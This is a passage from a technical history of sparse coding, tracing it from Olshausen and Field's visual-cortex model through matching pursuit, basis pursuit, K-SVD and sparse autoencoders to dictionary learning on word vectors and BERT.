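The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, in which σ sets the scale and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to reconstruction accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried three penalty functions S: the absolute value, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²). For the same sum of squares, all three give a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in fewer units. With σ = 1, for example, the logarithm gives a penalty of 1.39 for two units at 1 and 1.10 for a single unit at 1.414. The three functions led to similar results.

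George Harpur, who was working on a related network, pointed out that minimizing the cost amounts to finding the most probable code, given random noise in the picture and a prior belief that each coefficient is probably near zero. The choice of S sets the exact form of that belief.

Learning takes place in two nested loops. The inner loop holds the dictionary fixed and solves for the code of one patch. It changes each activation in the direction that reduces E, which, apart from a constant factor, means

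dz_i/dt = b_i − Σ_j C_ij z_j − (λ/σ) S′(z_i/σ)

Here b_i is the match between element *i* and the patch, found by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and summing the results. C_ij is the match between elements *i* and *j*, calculated the same way, and S′ is the slope of the penalty. The middle term comes from the squared error and provides the inhibition. Each unit suppresses another in proportion to its own activation and to the match between their elements.

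This settles the problem left open by the earlier dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), with the input (1, 1). The matches b are 1, 1 and 1.414, and the diagonal element overlaps each of the others by 0.707. Suppose the penalty pulls every active unit down with a constant strength of 0.1, and only the first two units are active at the start. They settle at 0.9 each. The diagonal unit then receives 1.414 − 0.707 × 1.8 = 0.141, which is more than 0.1, so it becomes active and begins to inhibit the others. It settles at 1.314 and the other two fall to zero, because each now receives only 1 − 0.707 × 1.314 = 0.071, too little to overcome the penalty. The code is sparse, but the penalty also shrinks the activations it does not eliminate, so the diagonal unit stays below the 1.414 that would reproduce the input exactly.

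In the Cognitron, inhibition depended on where units lay in the layer, and in Földiák's network it was learned from the units' joint activity. Here the dictionary determines the inhibition, so it changes whenever the dictionary does.

The outer loop then improves the dictionary. For each element d_i,

Δd_i = η ⟨z_i (x − Dz)⟩

where the brackets denote an average over many patches and η is the learning rate. The difference x − Dz is what the code has failed to reproduce, and each element moves toward this remainder in proportion to its activation. It is Hebb's rule with the remainder in place of the input. Mozer's later stages had also learned from a remainder, but one that only the earlier stages had left.

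Doubling the length of every element and halving every activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces the penalty, so minimizing this objective alone would let the elements grow without limit. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each element so that all the activations kept the same variance.

### What the dictionary contained

They first tested the method on artificial pictures with known components. Some pictures consisted of a few bright pixels, some of a few waves, and some of a few small, overlapping striped patches. In each case the method started from random elements and recovered the components. Principal component analysis could not have found the overlapping patches.

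For the main experiment, Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. They filtered the photographs to remove the highest frequencies and even out the amplitudes of the rest, since the squared error would otherwise depend mostly on coarse detail. They then trained a dictionary of 192 elements on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from the filtered photographs. The dictionary became stable after about 400,000 patches.

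Nearly all the elements were small edge-like stripes, each with its own position, angle and scale. Only those for the coarsest detail covered most of the patch. On average, the elements had a bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and 2 times for simple cells. A smaller dictionary of 144 elements, trained on patches of 12 by 12 pixels, gave similar results.

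Training also made the code sparser. The average information in a coefficient fell from 4.6 bits to 4.0 and the kurtosis rose from 7 to 20, with a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the variance. The kurtosis was already 7 with random, untrained elements because the inner loop makes any dictionary's code fairly sparse. The evidence that the learned elements were meaningful therefore came from their shapes, the artificial tests and the further increase in sparseness, not from the sparseness of the code alone.

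An element is the pattern that a unit adds to the reconstruction, and it can differ from the pattern that makes the unit respond. To compare the two, Olshausen and Field showed the trained network a single spot at each position and recorded each unit's activation. The resulting *receptive fields* looked much like the elements but were somewhat smaller, because inhibition makes units more selective.

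The learned elements were far simpler than Barlow's cardinal cells, and no unit responded to a tree or a rock. Many patches share an edge at the same position, but a patch of 16 by 16 pixels rarely contains a whole object. Each unit could be described on its own, as Barlow had hoped, but representing a picture still took a pattern of activity across many units. The paper left open the challenge of explaining the more complex responses of neurons later in the visual pathway.

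Its reference list includes Barlow and Földiák, but not Fukushima, Grossberg, Kohonen, or Rumelhart and Zipser. The paper lists Földiák's 1990 network among several methods "based on similar principles". Competitive learning therefore influenced sparse coding mainly through Földiák's work, and the reconstruction cost gave sparse coding a foundation that competition between units had not provided.

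In 1997, Olshausen and Field examined how an overcomplete dictionary affects the units' responses. The reconstruction Dz is a weighted sum of the entries of z, but the entries of z are not weighted sums of the input x. For example, in the dictionary of three directions, ignoring the shrinkage, the input (1, 0) activates only the first unit and (0, 1) only the second, but their sum, (1, 1), activates only the diagonal unit. Olshausen and Field suggested that this nonlinearity might explain why simple cells deviate slightly from the behaviour of linear filters. Their model also predicted specific interactions between cells that experimenters could look for.

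### Independent components

Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski, at the Salk Institute, reached similar filters from another direction. They had developed a method for separating mixed sounds, such as several people talking at once, and applied it to pictures. It assumes that each patch x is a mixture of hidden causes s that vary independently:

x = As

The method looks for a table of filters W such that u = Wx recovers the causes. This is *independent component analysis*.

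Uncorrelated outputs are not enough to identify W. Many different tables of filters make the outputs of natural pictures uncorrelated, and principal component analysis gives only one of them. Bell and Sejnowski describe another, in which each filter is a single bright pixel with a dark surround. Independence is a stronger condition, because it requires that knowing one output gives no information at all about another. For two outputs y_1 and y_2,

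H(y_1, y_2) = H(y_1) + H(y_2) − I(y_1, y_2)

where H is the information in an output or pair of outputs and I is the information that the two share. Bell and Sejnowski passed each filter's output through an S-shaped function and changed the filters to increase the joint information on the left. This generally reduces the shared information on the right.

Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Most of the filters became small, oriented edge detectors. The filters' outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.0, compared with 3.7 for the principal components and 4.5 for the single-pixel filters, even though sparseness was not part of the stated aim.

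This result is not fully independent support for sparse coding. The two methods have different aims, but Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge that their S-shaped function amounts to an assumption that the causes are sparse. They also write that the work of Olshausen and Field motivated their experiment on pictures. Graham describes the two approaches as simultaneous and independent, which is fair for Bell and Sejnowski's underlying method, published in 1995 for separating sounds, but not for the later experiment.

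Graham also calls the methods mathematically equivalent, which is true only in a restricted case. Independent component analysis in this form has as many filters as input dimensions, so W is the inverse of A and one multiplication gives the code. Sparse coding allows an overcomplete dictionary and may ignore directions in which the data barely vary. It has no such inverse, so it must solve for the code of each patch. It also does not require the coefficients to be independent or even uncorrelated.

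Part of the filters' resemblance to the cortex came from how the researchers had prepared the photographs. Bell and Sejnowski's filters were mostly tuned to very fine detail, whereas cells in the cortex cover several octaves of spatial frequency. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their method on photographs that Olshausen had filtered, it produced elements at several scales, much like those of Olshausen and Field.

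### Comparison with the visual cortex

Olshausen and Field had concluded that accurate reconstruction and sparseness were *sufficient* to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells. This does not imply that the brain optimizes for them, and as more methods produced edge-like filters, each method explained less about simple cells. Bell and Sejnowski list several other methods, including one by Schmidhuber and colleagues in which each unit learns to be unpredictable from the rest, and several that use the learning rule of Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro. *Sparse coding with a somato-dendritic rule* (Drix, Hafner and Schmuker, 2020) cites an analysis by Brito and Gerstner, which found that the exact form of the rule is not critical for a broad family of Hebbian rules. Graham mentions that early convolutional networks, though supervised, also learned such filters while learning to classify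 pictures.

Edges are so prominent in natural scenes that almost any method sensitive to more than pairwise correlations seems to find them. Finding edges is therefore good evidence about the structure of photographs, but much weaker evidence about what the cortex computes.

Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, report that the 1996 model did not perfectly match recorded cells in earlier comparisons. Recorded receptive fields include small round spots and long edges as well as striped patches. Rehn and Sommer reproduced this variety by limiting the number of active units, whereas Olshausen and Field had penalized the units' total activity. A dictionary with four times as many elements as pixels gave a similar range of shapes even with the penalty on total activity, though nobody had compared it with the cells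 in numerical detail.

Another difficulty concerned learning. Olshausen and Field stated that a network could carry out both of their loops with local connections, and described one in which the outputs feed back to form a reconstruction. Zylberberg and colleagues objected that their rule for changing a weight depends on the activations and weights of every other unit. In the notation of Földiák's rules, the two kinds of rule are

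Δq_ij = β y_i (x_j − Σ_k y_k q_kj)

Δq_ij = β y_i (x_j − y_i q_ij)

The first rule subtracts the reconstruction produced by all the units, while the second subtracts only unit *i*'s own contribution. Both descriptions are defensible, because the first rule is local if other cells calculate the remainder and deliver it to each connection. There was no evidence that the cortex contains such cells.

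Zylberberg and colleagues combined the second rule with lateral inhibition and thresholds modelled on Földiák's. When y_i can only be 0 or 1, the second rule is the one Földiák had used for input weights. They proved that it approximates the first rule on average when activity is very sparse and uncorrelated, because the other units then contribute little to the sum. Földiák's network did not explicitly minimize reconstruction error, but this result shows that rules like its own come close to doing so. Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009) had already shown that a network with local rules of this type could solve Földiák's bars problem and learn striped filters from natural images.

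The simulated network had 1,536 units for patches of 256 pixels. The units communicated by brief pulses, as nerve cells do, and the network used about 75 pulses to describe a patch. After training on Olshausen and Field's photographs, its receptive fields included spots, stripes and long edges. Zylberberg and colleagues compared these fields with recordings of 250 cells from macaque monkeys by fitting each field with a striped patch of adjustable width and length. The model's fields covered the whole range of the monkeys' fields.

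This match is better than the one in 1996, but still limited. The fitting procedure worked for only 116 of the 250 cells and 299 of the model's units, and the cells and units can cover the same range of shapes without each shape being equally common in both. The model also used the same photographs and filtering as the earlier work.

Drix and colleagues questioned the need for adjustable thresholds. In most such networks the thresholds have to adjust faster than the input weights, but the corresponding changes in living tissue take days rather than minutes. They built a network without adjustable thresholds, in which learned inhibition alone kept activity low, and it still developed edge filters. When they held the inhibitory weights constant, every unit learned the same unselective receptive field. As in Inanaga's test of the Cognitron, some form of competition was necessary, but several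 forms worked.

Whether the cortex uses a sparse code is a separate question, which recordings can address more directly. Graham, who is writing a book on the subject with Field, cites a large study in which Saskia de Vries and colleagues found highly sparse responses across the visual cortex of mice. He also argues that nerve impulses use too much energy for many cells to be active at once. Zylberberg and colleagues mention that dense activity has also been reported, and note that there is no agreed standard for how sparse a cortical response must be to count as sparse. Another objection is that the retina receives the same scenes but has round receptive fields instead of oriented ones. Graham agrees, but replies that round fields still give sparser responses than other filters that remove correlations equally well.

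Olshausen and Field made modest claims about what their discipline had explained. In 2005 they published "How Close Are We to Understanding V1?". An earlier version, listed in Olshausen's *Publications*, was titled "What is the other 85% of V1 doing", implying that existing theories covered about 15 per cent of the area's function. In 2004 slides, also titled *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen wrote that much about V1 was still not understood and that admitting this "opens the door to new theories".

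## Sparse coding as an engineering method, 1993–2015

Olshausen and Field wanted to explain the visual cortex. Engineers faced half of the same problem, because they often already had a dictionary and needed only to find a sparse code for each new signal. For example, a recording may contain both clicks and steady tones. As with Field's pictures of dots and waves, a dictionary of single moments suits only the clicks, and a dictionary of pure waves suits only the tones. Joining the two gives an overcomplete dictionary in which the whole recording has a short description, though that description can be hard to find.

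Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 7 × 10^19 ways to choose ten elements from a dictionary of 441. Davis, Mallat and Zhang note in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (1994) that finding the best code is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Engineers therefore looked for shortcuts, and later for conditions under which those shortcuts find the best code.

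### Matching pursuit

Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, introduced a method that picks one element at a time. It starts with a remainder r equal to the input. At each step it calculates the match d · r between the remainder and every element d. It then takes the element with the strongest match, positive or negative, and subtracts it in that amount:

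r ← r − (d · r) d

Every dictionary element has length 1. The procedure repeats on each new remainder until the remainder is small or the code reaches the user's limit on elements. Mozer had subtracted winners in much the same way but used a new cluster at each stage, whereas matching pursuit reuses one dictionary throughout.

Matching pursuit can use more directions than necessary. With the three directions used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), the input (2, 1) has matches of 2, 1 and 2.121, so the method first takes 2.121 of the diagonal. That accounts for (1.5, 1.5) and leaves (0.5, −0.5), which the other two directions match equally well. The method then takes 0.5 of the first direction and −0.5 of the second. It uses all three directions, although 1 of the first and 1.414 of the diagonal would have been enough.

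The method took too much of the diagonal at the start. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, 1993) modified it to recalculate all the amounts after each choice. In the example, this version chooses the diagonal and one other direction, recalculates both amounts, and produces an exact code with two elements.

Matching pursuit and its orthogonal version were each invented several times. According to *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004), statisticians already knew matching pursuit as projection pursuit regression, mathematicians call it the pure greedy algorithm, and a second group brought it to signal processing independently of Mallat and Zhang. Many researchers also developed the orthogonal version independently, the earliest apparently in 1989. Mozer similarly reinvented vector quantization by accident.

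### Basis pursuit

A method that chooses one element at a time can make an early mistake that takes many later steps to correct. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001; first published in 1998) gives the example of two waves with almost the same frequency. Matching pursuit first chose a frequency between the two and then added a long series of corrections. Orthogonal matching pursuit can also fail. Chen constructed a dictionary of 1,024 elements and a signal made of ten of them, for which orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the other 1,014 elements first.

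Basis pursuit considers all the elements at once. Among the codes that reproduce the input exactly, it selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, or *L1 norm*:

minimize Σ_i |z_i| subject to Dz = x

For the input (2, 1), basis pursuit selects the code (1, 0, 1.414) because the absolute values of its coefficients have the smallest sum, 2.414. The sum is 3 for the code (2, 1, 0) and 3.121 for the code that matching pursuit finds. Basis pursuit also separated the two close frequencies.

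Writing each z_i as the difference of two nonnegative numbers turns this into a linear program, a type of problem that economists and engineers had long known how to solve. Mathematicians had recognised the equivalence in the 1950s, but the programs were too large for solvers before the 1990s. One signal of 8,192 samples led to a program with 212,992 variables. For noisy signals, Chen and colleagues no longer required exact reconstruction and instead balanced the squared error against the L1 norm. This gives Olshausen and Field's objective function with the absolute value as its penalty.

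### When there is only one answer

A sparse code is weak evidence of what produced a signal if other codes for that signal are equally sparse. Suppose two different codes, each with m active elements, reproduce the same input. Their difference is a combination of at most 2m elements that adds up to zero. If no 2m elements of the dictionary can cancel in this way, the code is unique. In a plane, any three directions can cancel, so only codes with a single active element are certain to be unique. With a dictionary of three directions, the input (2, 1) can have three different codes with two active elements each.

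Checking every set of elements would take too long for a large dictionary, so researchers use a simpler measure. The *coherence* of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its elements:

µ = max |d_i · d_j|, for i ≠ j

It is 0 if all the elements are at right angles and 1 if two of them are identical. Tropp proved that if an input has an exact code with m active elements, and

m < ½ (1/µ + 1)

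then no other code is as sparse, and both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit find it. With a coherence of 0.1, this covers codes with up to five active elements. With 0.8, it covers only codes with one. Recovery is therefore certain when the elements overlap little and few enough of them are active.

The guarantee is narrow because an overcomplete dictionary can't have an arbitrarily low coherence. With 441 elements in 64 dimensions, the coherence is at least 0.116, so the guarantee covers at most four active elements. A single pair of near duplicates weakens it much further, even if the other elements are well separated. Tropp gives a finer measure that adds up the overlaps between one element and several others. The guarantee describes the worst case, and both methods often succeed with many more active elements than it covers.

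Real signals are also noisy and never exactly sparse. Noise makes the search for a sparse code unstable in general, but Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, prove that it is stable when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary is favorable. For signals that are only roughly sparse, Tropp bounds the error. If each element's overlaps with any four others add up to at most a third, orthogonal matching pursuit finds a four-element code with at most five times the error of the best four-element code.

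### Learning the dictionary with K-SVD

These results assume that the dictionary is known. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) learned it from examples in *K-SVD*. They cited Olshausen and Field and kept their two alternating stages, but made both faster. The first stage finds a code for every example, usually by orthogonal matching pursuit. The second updates the dictionary elements one at a time. For each element, it takes the examples that use it, subtracts what the other elements contribute, and finds the direction that best fits the remainder, along with a new amount for each example. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives this direction directly, whereas Olshausen and Field moved toward it in small steps.

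If each example may use only one element, with a coefficient of 1, K-SVD becomes K-means, the usual method for sorting data into clusters. K-means assigns each example to the nearest center and then moves each center to the average of its examples. Rumelhart and Zipser's winning units did nearly the same thing, one pattern at a time. Competitive learning is therefore close to a special case of dictionary learning in which only one element is active for each example.

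K-SVD also inherited some of the problems of k-means. When a dictionary element was hardly used, Aharon and colleagues replaced it with the example that the dictionary represented worst. They also replaced an element this way when it became too similar to another. They justified the replacement by assuming that all elements are equally important, an assumption similar to the one behind DeSieno's conscience mechanism.

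To test whether K-SVD recovers a true dictionary, Aharon and colleagues made one with 50 random elements in 20 dimensions. They generated 1,500 examples, each a mixture of three elements, and added varying amounts of noise. K-SVD found more of the original elements than two other methods, though one of them came closer to K-SVD's results when the dictionary was smaller and the method was run for longer.

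In a companion paper, the same three researchers proved that examples can determine a dictionary, except for the order and scale of its elements. The codes must be sparse enough to be unique, and every combination of active elements must occur often enough. With three active elements out of 50, there are 19,600 combinations, and the proof requires at least four examples of each, or 78,400 in total. K-SVD succeeded in its test with far fewer. But both the proof and the test concern data generated from a sparse dictionary. When Aharon and colleagues trained K-SVD on patches of face photographs, they could show that the learned dictionary was good at filling in missing pixels, but they had no original dictionary to compare it with.

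### The locally competitive algorithm

Linear programming does not look much like anything a brain might do. In 2008 Christopher Rozell, Olshausen and two colleagues described a network that solves the L1 problem by lateral inhibition, in *Sparse Coding via Thresholding and Local Competition in Neural Circuits*. Each unit in their *locally competitive algorithm* has an internal level u_i as well as an activation z_i. The activation is zero while the level is below a threshold λ, and u_i − λ once it is above. The levels change according to

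τ du_i/dt = b_i − u_i − Σ_(j≠i) (d_i · d_j) z_j

where b_i is again the match between element *i* and the input, and τ sets the speed. The last term is the inhibition from Olshausen and Field's inner loop, which had no separate internal level. When the network settles, its activations minimize half the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm. With a threshold, a unit that is below it has an activation of exactly zero and inhibits nothing, so only the few active units affect the rest.

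For example, a dictionary might contain the elements (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). For the input (1, 0), matching each element separately gives coefficients of 1 and 0.8, and adding the elements in those amounts gives (1.64, 0.48), which is far from the input. The elements overlap by 0.8, so when the first unit has an activation of 1, it inhibits the second by 0.8. This cancels the second unit's input exactly, and the first unit reproduces the input alone. With a threshold of 0.1, the first unit settles at 0.9 and inhibits the second by 0.72. That leaves the second at 0.08, which is below the threshold, so it stays inactive.

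This competition takes time. If the network starts from zero and advances in steps of τ/2, the activations are 0.4 and 0.3 after the first step and 0.53 and 0.34 after the second. The second unit's activation then declines slowly and reaches zero only at the twenty-first step. With less overlap, it would reach zero sooner.

### Guessing the code in one pass

Twenty steps take little time for one input, but learning a dictionary can take hundreds of thousands of inputs, and an object-recognition system has to process images as they arrive. An *amortised encoder* avoids repeating the steps for each input. It is a network that learns to predict the sparse code in a single pass, so most of the computation happens once, during training.

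Yann LeCun's group at New York University developed encoders of this kind from 2006. In the version that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and LeCun described in 2008, the cost has a third term:

E = |x − Dz|² + λ Σ_i |z_i| + α |z − f(x)|²

Here f is the encoder, and α sets how closely the code z must match the encoder's prediction. During training, the network still solves for each code, so the units still compete, and f learns to predict the resulting code. After training, f replaces the solver. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found that the predicted codes worked better for recognizing objects than the exact ones.

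Karol Gregor and LeCun kept part of the competition in 2010. They started from iterative thresholding, a standard solver that repeats the step

z ← h(Wx + Sz)

where h sets small values to zero and shrinks the others. In the original solver, W and S follow from the dictionary, and S contains the overlaps between elements with a negative sign, so each round applies lateral inhibition once. Gregor and LeCun stopped after a small fixed number of rounds and trained W, S and the thresholds to bring the result as close as possible to the true code. One version, based on a faster solver, needed about a tenth of that solver's computation for the same error. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, credit this work with starting a whole literature on turning iterative solvers into networks.

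A sparse autoencoder drops S. It computes z = h(Wx + b), reconstructs the input as Dz, and learns W, b and D together, without solving for the best code. Its early versions differ in how they keep the code sparse. Andrew Ng, whose group at Stanford University had published a fast solver for sparse coding in 2006, described one version in lecture notes in 2011. This version penalizes any hidden unit whose average activation over the training data departs from a small target, such as 0.05. Földiák's thresholds had similarly held each unit to a target. Another version penalizes the L1 norm of the code. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) attribute this version to Adam Coates and Ng (2011), though the penalty itself goes back to basis pursuit and to Olshausen and Field.

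Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, at the University of Toronto, enforced sparsity without a penalty. Their *k-sparse* autoencoder of 2013 keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, much like the network that Hinton had considered in 1989. When they trained it on handwritten digits, the units resembled small pieces of pen strokes if k was large and much larger parts of a digit if k was small. A small k also left many units dead, so Makhzani and Frey began training with a larger k and lowered it gradually. Their *winner-take-all* autoencoder of 2015 instead keeps the largest few per cent of each unit's activations across a batch of inputs. Every unit therefore wins for some inputs, which was also the aim of DeSieno's conscience mechanism.

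### What speed cost

A one-pass encoder is faster but lacks the inhibition through which one unit's activation can make another's unnecessary. Training cannot always make up for this, as the three directions from the earlier examples show. In the sparsest codes, the diagonal unit is inactive for the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) and active for (1, 1). Suppose the unit only applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is below the threshold for (2, 0) and (0, 2), it is also below the threshold for their midpoint, (1, 1), so no weights can give the right code for all three inputs. The locally competitive algorithm activates the right unit for each of them.

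Keeping only the k largest activations restores some competition. With k = 1 and the dictionary elements as weights, the encoder activates the right unit for each of the three inputs. With k = 2, it also activates the diagonal unit for (2, 0), where it is not needed. Spratling and Johnson had objected to a fixed number of winners for a similar reason.

Coherence gives a measure of the loss. Suppose an encoder uses the dictionary elements as its weights and keeps the m best matches, and let ρ be the smallest active amount divided by the largest. The right elements are certain to win if

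m < ½ (ρ/µ + 1)

When all the amounts are equal, this is the same as Tropp's bound. But with a coherence of 0.1 and a smallest amount one fifth of the largest, the limit falls from five active elements to one. An absent element that overlaps with a strong one can then match the input better than a weak element that is present. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by subtracting the strong element before selecting the weak one, and its limit is still five.

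Even when an encoder selects the right dictionary elements, the strengths of their matches with the input are not the coefficients needed to rebuild it. Chen and colleagues warned in 1998 against confusing the two. A trained encoder can correct for some of this because its weights can differ from the dictionary. But Costa and colleagues note that one-pass recovery is guaranteed only when coherence, the overlap between dictionary elements, is low, and the concepts behind natural data may overlap strongly. In their tests on handwritten digits with ten active units, one-pass autoencoders stopped improving as the dictionary grew, while an encoder that ran matching pursuit kept improving.

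### Recognition and the cat neuron

In 2011 most people wanted sparse codes as input for a classifier, so few would have worried about these errors. Labelled images were scarce, so Ng's group had proposed learning a dictionary from unlabelled ones and training the classifier on the resulting codes. Other researchers replaced vector quantization with sparse coding in standard recognition systems and got better results.

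Coates and Ng then tested separately how much the dictionary and the encoder contributed. They found that randomly chosen patches of the training images worked about as well as a learned dictionary, and that a simple one-pass encoder was often good enough. Sparse features could therefore be produced with little computation. The results also meant that good recognition was no evidence that the dictionary had found the real parts of a picture, since a classifier needs codes that differ between classes, whether or not any single unit means something.

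The best-known result of this period came from a nine-layer sparse autoencoder that Quoc Le, Ng, Jeff Dean and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained in 2012 on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos. The network had about a billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. The researchers then used labelled pictures to search for single units that responded to particular things. The best unit for faces distinguished them from other pictures with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". Another unit detected cats with 74.8 per cent accuracy and became famous as the "cat neuron".

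Le and colleagues showed that a network can develop a detector for a whole kind of object without labels, and they compared these detectors to grandmother cells. But the cat unit was wrong about a quarter of the time, even though it was the best of a very large number of units. The researchers looked for units that matched categories they already had in mind, so they did not establish what a typical unit represented.

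Later that year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image recognition contest. They trained it by backpropagation on 1.2 million labelled pictures, with no unsupervised stage, in less than a week on two graphics cards. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

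Interest in sparse coding for recognition fell quickly after that. Many researchers had used unsupervised learning to give deep networks a good starting point, because backpropagation alone had trained them poorly. More labels, faster hardware and better kinds of units made this step unnecessary. Supervised networks also learned general features on their own. Barez and colleagues describe how Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found edge detectors in AlexNet's early layers and detectors for more complex patterns in deeper ones. Researchers soon showed that a network trained on ImageNet provided good features for other tasks with few labels. The shortage of labels for such tasks had been the main practical reason to learn features without supervision. Sparse methods remained in use for reconstructing signals, as in medical imaging and image restoration.

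## How sparse coding reached language models, 2012–2022

While image recognition was moving away from sparse coding, researchers working on text found a use for it. From 2013, many of them represented words as *word vectors*, lists of about 300 numbers that a program learns from which words occur near one another. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, and some differences between vectors carry meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". But the individual numbers usually have no meaning that a person could name.

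### Sparse codes for words

Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell, at Carnegie Mellon University, built sparse word vectors in 2012, shortly before dense ones became popular. They started from counts of how often words occur together and learned a vector for each word with few nonzero entries, none of them negative.

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) converted existing dense word vectors into sparse ones. They minimized the squared error plus the L1 norm of the code, as in basis pursuit for noisy signals, with a small extra penalty on the size of the dictionary elements. They cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the idea of an overcomplete code. Vectors of 300 numbers became vectors of 3,000, with 91 per cent of the entries equal to zero. An average word therefore had about 270 nonzero entries, nearly as many as before.

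To test whether the entries meant anything, Faruqui and colleagues used a puzzle that Murphy's group had also used. A judge sees four words that rank highest on one entry of the code and a fifth that ranks low on it, and has to pick the odd one out. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", for example, the odd one out is "identity". Three judges averaged 57 per cent correct with the original vectors and 71 per cent with the sparse ones, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The test covered only the 25 entries that varied most in each set of vectors, so it is weak evidence about the thousands of others.

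A word with several meanings has only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had. They assumed that the topic of a text drifts slowly and that a word becomes more likely the closer its vector is to the current topic. For a word w with two senses, they then proved that

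v_w ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) v₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) v₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times each sense occurs. If "tie" meant clothing 300 times and a drawn match 100 times, its vector would be about three quarters of the first sense and one quarter of the second. They tested this by merging random pairs of words into single made-up words and learning new vectors for them. With ten pairs, the new vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

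One cannot recover the senses from the sum alone, since a vector can be split up in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore coded all the words with one dictionary, so that the clothing sense of "tie" would have to share a direction with "trousers" and "blouse". They used K-SVD with about 2,000 elements, which they called "discourse atoms", and allowed each word at most five. The atoms for "tie" corresponded to clothes, sports seasons, goalless matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singers are a mistake, and such mistakes were common because a word with fewer than five senses still gets five atoms. The researchers discarded about 100 atoms that seemed to mean nothing.

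They chose the size of the dictionary by running the method several times from different random starts. Many of the atoms from one run had close counterparts in another, and merging two dictionaries gave one of about the same size. This is better evidence than a list of good examples, because a direction found in only one run may be an accident. Since 2,000 atoms are far fewer than the senses in an English dictionary, each atom marks a broad topic. In a test of picking out a word's true senses from a list of 20 that included senses of other words, the method performed about as well as graduate students who were not native speakers.

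### A dictionary for a transformer

Olshausen took part in the next two steps. By then he worked at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied nonnegative sparse coding to several kinds of word vectors in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*. They cited both the 1990s work on images and the papers by Murphy, Faruqui and Arora. They also mentioned that Subramanian and colleagues had applied a k-sparse autoencoder to word vectors in 2018, several years before sparse autoencoders became well known in the study of language.

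Zhang and colleagues objected to allowing every word the same number of elements, because some words have more aspects of meaning than others. Their method let the number vary, and it split "apple" into elements for technology, fruit, dessert and organism. "China" had an element for crockery as well as one for countries, because the training text did not distinguish capital from lowercase letters. "So" had an element for German, because it is also a German word.

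Adding an element to a word vector could change the word in a predictable way. "King" plus the "female" element gave "queen", and "hospital" plus the "vehicle" element gave "ambulance". This is stronger evidence of an element's meaning than a list of typical words, because it tests the effect of adding the element. Zhang and colleagues could not interpret just under 10 per cent of the elements. Some of these were active for more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others seemed to group rare words regardless of meaning.

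A word vector is the same wherever the word occurs. In a *transformer*, the design behind current language models, each word starts with such a vector, and successive layers adjust it to fit the surrounding text. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to BERT, a transformer with 12 layers and 768 numbers per word at each layer. The co-authors included Olshausen and LeCun. LeCun's group had developed amortised encoders, but this paper computed each code iteratively, in up to 1,000 steps, so the dictionary elements still competed to explain each input. Because each layer adds its result to what it received, Yun and colleagues expected elements to persist from layer to layer, and learned one dictionary for all the layers.

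One element came to represent "left" as a verb meaning "departed". At the input it responded equally to other uses, such as "left hand", but by the fourth layer it distinguished the verb from them almost completely. A simple classifier using only this element identified the verb slightly better than a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another element responded to measurements repeated in a second unit, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". This pattern appeared in none of the 200 examples that activated the element most strongly at layers 4 and 6, but in 64.5 per cent of them at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 10. Elements most active in the later layers included one for repeated phrases and one for the openings of biographies.

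Yun and colleagues tested one label, for an element that responds to strings of adjectives, by writing new sentences. The element's activation was 9.5 for a phrase from a music review, 9.2 when they replaced the adjectives with similar ones, 6.2 with neutral adjectives, and zero for an unrelated sentence. Most labels were based only on the examples that activated an element most strongly, and not all of those examples fit the label. The examples for an element labelled "male name" include sentences about a mushroom, *Mutinus elegans*, and a dinosaur, *Camarasaurus grandis*. Many of the others contain "Jr." or "the elder", so the element may respond to whatever follows a name.

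### Readable and polysemantic units

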